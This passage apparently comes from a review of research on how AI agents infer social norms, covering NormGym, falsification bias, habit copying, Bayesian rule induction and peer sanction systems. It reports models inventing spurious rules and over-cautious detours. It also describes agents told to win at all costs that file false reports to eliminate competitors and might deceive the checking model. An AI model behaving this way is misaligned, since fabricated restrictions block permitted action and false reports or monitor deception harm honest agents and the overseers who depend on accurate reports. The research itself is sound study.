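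These correlations are modest, and the experiment didn't control the number of demonstrations. Since every episode in the comparison includes a breach, and the group nearly always objected to breaches, the demonstrations may have helped mostly by making the objection easier to interpret. The chat norms are also more familiar than NormGym's. Even so, all six models followed norms requiring informal address much more reliably than norms requiring formal address (99% versus 64% on average), which suggests that their usual manner interfered with following the formal norms.

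### Why a wrong belief can last

Models may also fail to look for evidence against their own guesses. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a classic psychology puzzle. The model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and is told whether each one fits. Suppose the model is given 2, 4, 6 and guesses "increasing even numbers", but the rule is "any three increasing numbers". If it proposes 8, 10, 12, it gets a yes that doesn't expose the mistake, because that triple fits both rules. If it proposes 1, 2, 3, the yes refutes its guess, because those numbers aren't all even.

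The models often proposed only triples that fitted their guess. Prompts that encouraged them to consider the opposite raised the average share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. A similar prompt might help in NormGym, but nobody appears to have tried it there.

In the café, a newcomer has an additional reason not to test a belief, because it may lose 20 points by doing so. As in apple tasting, a newcomer that avoids a permitted door won't discover the mistake by itself. Its best protection against this over-caution is to watch the other agents, because it can learn that the door is permitted by seeing them use it, without risking any points.

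### Habits that aren't norms

Watching others also carries the risk of mistaking a habit for a rule, as with the housekeeper's detour round the study.

Li and colleagues tested whether irrelevant habits interfere with learning, using eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly. They gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six norms. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a door, and in one of these it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way. These eight norms were the model's best, so the test probably underestimates how much irrelevant habits would interfere with learning other norms.

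The written beliefs contain many rules that don't exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, again acting as judge, classed 43% of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs as spurious. In one case, Claude correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but also invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Such over-caution barely affects joint success, because a newcomer that takes an unnecessary detour still passes as long as it finishes its errand. Claude completed 95.7% of its goals on average.

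In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found much more indiscriminate copying. Their newcomer joins a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group has one of 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning with it. Otherwise they reply "No response", a one-bit sanction, so the newcomer has to work out what it did wrong.

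The newcomer could not learn the norms from a memory of the previous ten discussions alone, even with Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's drafts to match. This helped a good deal, but results varied by norm type and model. They also gave individual group members quirks that nobody enforced. In general, the better a model followed the norm, the more quirks it copied, and many models copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm.

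Comparing the members would have exposed the quirks. If one agent writes only in lower case and another uses capitals without losing access to the discussion, then lower case can't be compulsory. The models didn't make this inference reliably, even when copying a quirk left less room for the rest of the message. Wynn and colleagues tested this by limiting messages to 200 words and introducing long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model. Young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, according to earlier research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

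### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues also tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, how to learn norms in general. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, working within one family at a time. They compared four kinds of exercise.

| Training exercise | Accuracy on that exercise, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
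| Choose a permitted and efficient move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model improved considerably at every exercise, but little of this carried over to the café. The best result there was seven successes in 51 tests (13.7%). Some of that improvement may come from an earlier stage of training rather than from the exercises, because three of the four versions first learned from recordings of successful runs. The fourth, which only judged other agents' moves, skipped this stage and did no better in the café than the untrained model.

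Training also didn't make the models noticeably better at learning from others. One possible reason is that they had only the much shorter memory in the café, whereas Li and colleagues describe the training examples as containing the history of the episode so far, including the sanctions that other agents received.

### A learner that uses compliance and violations

A learner can use other agents' behaviour far more systematically. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built one for a simulated community that grows apples beside a river. The learner assumes that the others know a shared set of norms and usually follow them while pursuing their own interests. It has a list of 68 candidate norms and updates its belief in each norm $\nu$ whenever it sees another agent take act $a$ in situation $s$:

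$$P(\nu\mid s,a)\propto P(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu).$$

$P(a\mid s,\nu)$ is the probability that an agent who knows about the norm would take that action. The learner calculates it by planning from the other agent's position. A norm against taking apples from a neighbour's land becomes more plausible if agents keep passing them up, and less plausible if someone takes one. Passing up the apples suggests a norm much as a detour suggests a constraint in inverse constraint learning.

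This method would need very little evidence to drop the belief that GPT-5.6 Sol held for so long. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that agents must stay at least six squares away from other groups. An agent that knew of such a norm would come closer 1% of the time, and an agent not bound by it would do so 50% of the time. Seeing one such move lowers the learner's confidence to 66%, and seeing a second lowers it to 4%.

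In the main test, the learner watched three experienced agents who practised five norms. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the true norms on average, without any sanctions. Earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the learner believed in were real, which means it held roughly nine false ones. The share of its beliefs that were correct fell as it watched for longer. After 75 steps that share was 47%, though the learner had found only 25% of the true norms.

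Some of the false norms came from coincidences. The cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so nobody walked around while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with true ones. Because the learner updated each candidate separately, it gave credit to similar norms even when one norm already explained the agents' behaviour. The learner also missed a real obligation to pay the cleaner, because the farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner to hand over the apples.

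Sanctions could help separate overlapping norms, but they wouldn't correct the mistake about the river. As long as the river stays clean, nobody can walk around while it is dirty and show that no sanction follows.

The comparison with language models also isn't entirely fair, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner starts with a list of candidate norms that includes the right ones, while a newcomer in NormGym has to come up with the norms. A language model could propose the candidates and leave the counting to a Bayesian method. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models to propose candidates.

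In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe a learner that records an approval whenever one agent could punish another and doesn't. For example, a driver who could honk at another car but doesn't counts as approving of its driving. The learner trains a classifier on all the approvals and disapprovals in the community, so it can learn what the group permits without testing the rules itself. This depends on members punishing what the group really forbids.

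### When peers abuse sanctions

In NormGym, the simulation imposes every sanction and never makes a mistake. In real communities, members usually impose the sanctions, and they may have their own motives. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies language model agents that can report each other. The agents compete at advertising products on social media, answering users' questions, or catching fish from a shared lake. They all know the norms, so they don't have to infer them. In the simplest system, any report immediately removes the accused agent.

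Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt trained some of them on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and instructed others to win at all costs. The bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the advertising and question-answering settings, the specially trained agents also filed many false reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to eliminate a competitor. Good agents then disappeared from these two settings nearly as fast as bad ones.

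On the lake, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Overfishing reduces everyone's catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. Agents told to win at all costs made false reports there too, and most of the population was gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This filtered out many false reports, but an agent could keep filing them at no cost. Removing anyone whose report failed the check discouraged abuse, but it also punished honest mistakes. Their most consistent system, EscRepVote, gives each agent a reputation instead:

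$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

Here $v$ is the number of reports that passed the check, $f$ is the number that failed, and $k$ sets how heavily failures count. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With $k=3$, one failed report cuts this to 1/3, so its next report triggers a check only if other agents report the same target. A second failure cuts it to 1/6. The growing penalty stops an agent from regaining influence by mixing true reports with false ones.

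Ye and Steinhardt tested five systems in 12 combinations of setting and bad agent. EscRepVote ranked first or second at separating bad agents from good ones in 11 of the 12. It still relies on the checking model, which a sophisticated agent might learn to deceive.

False reports can also mislead anyone trying to learn the norms by watching. The agents in these simulations see who was removed in the previous round, but not who reported them or why. If good and bad agents are removed at the same rate, a removal is no evidence of a violation. In NormGym, a newcomer can safely trust every sanction. One that did so in these simulations might conclude that an honest advertisement was forbidden after a competitor falsely reported its author.
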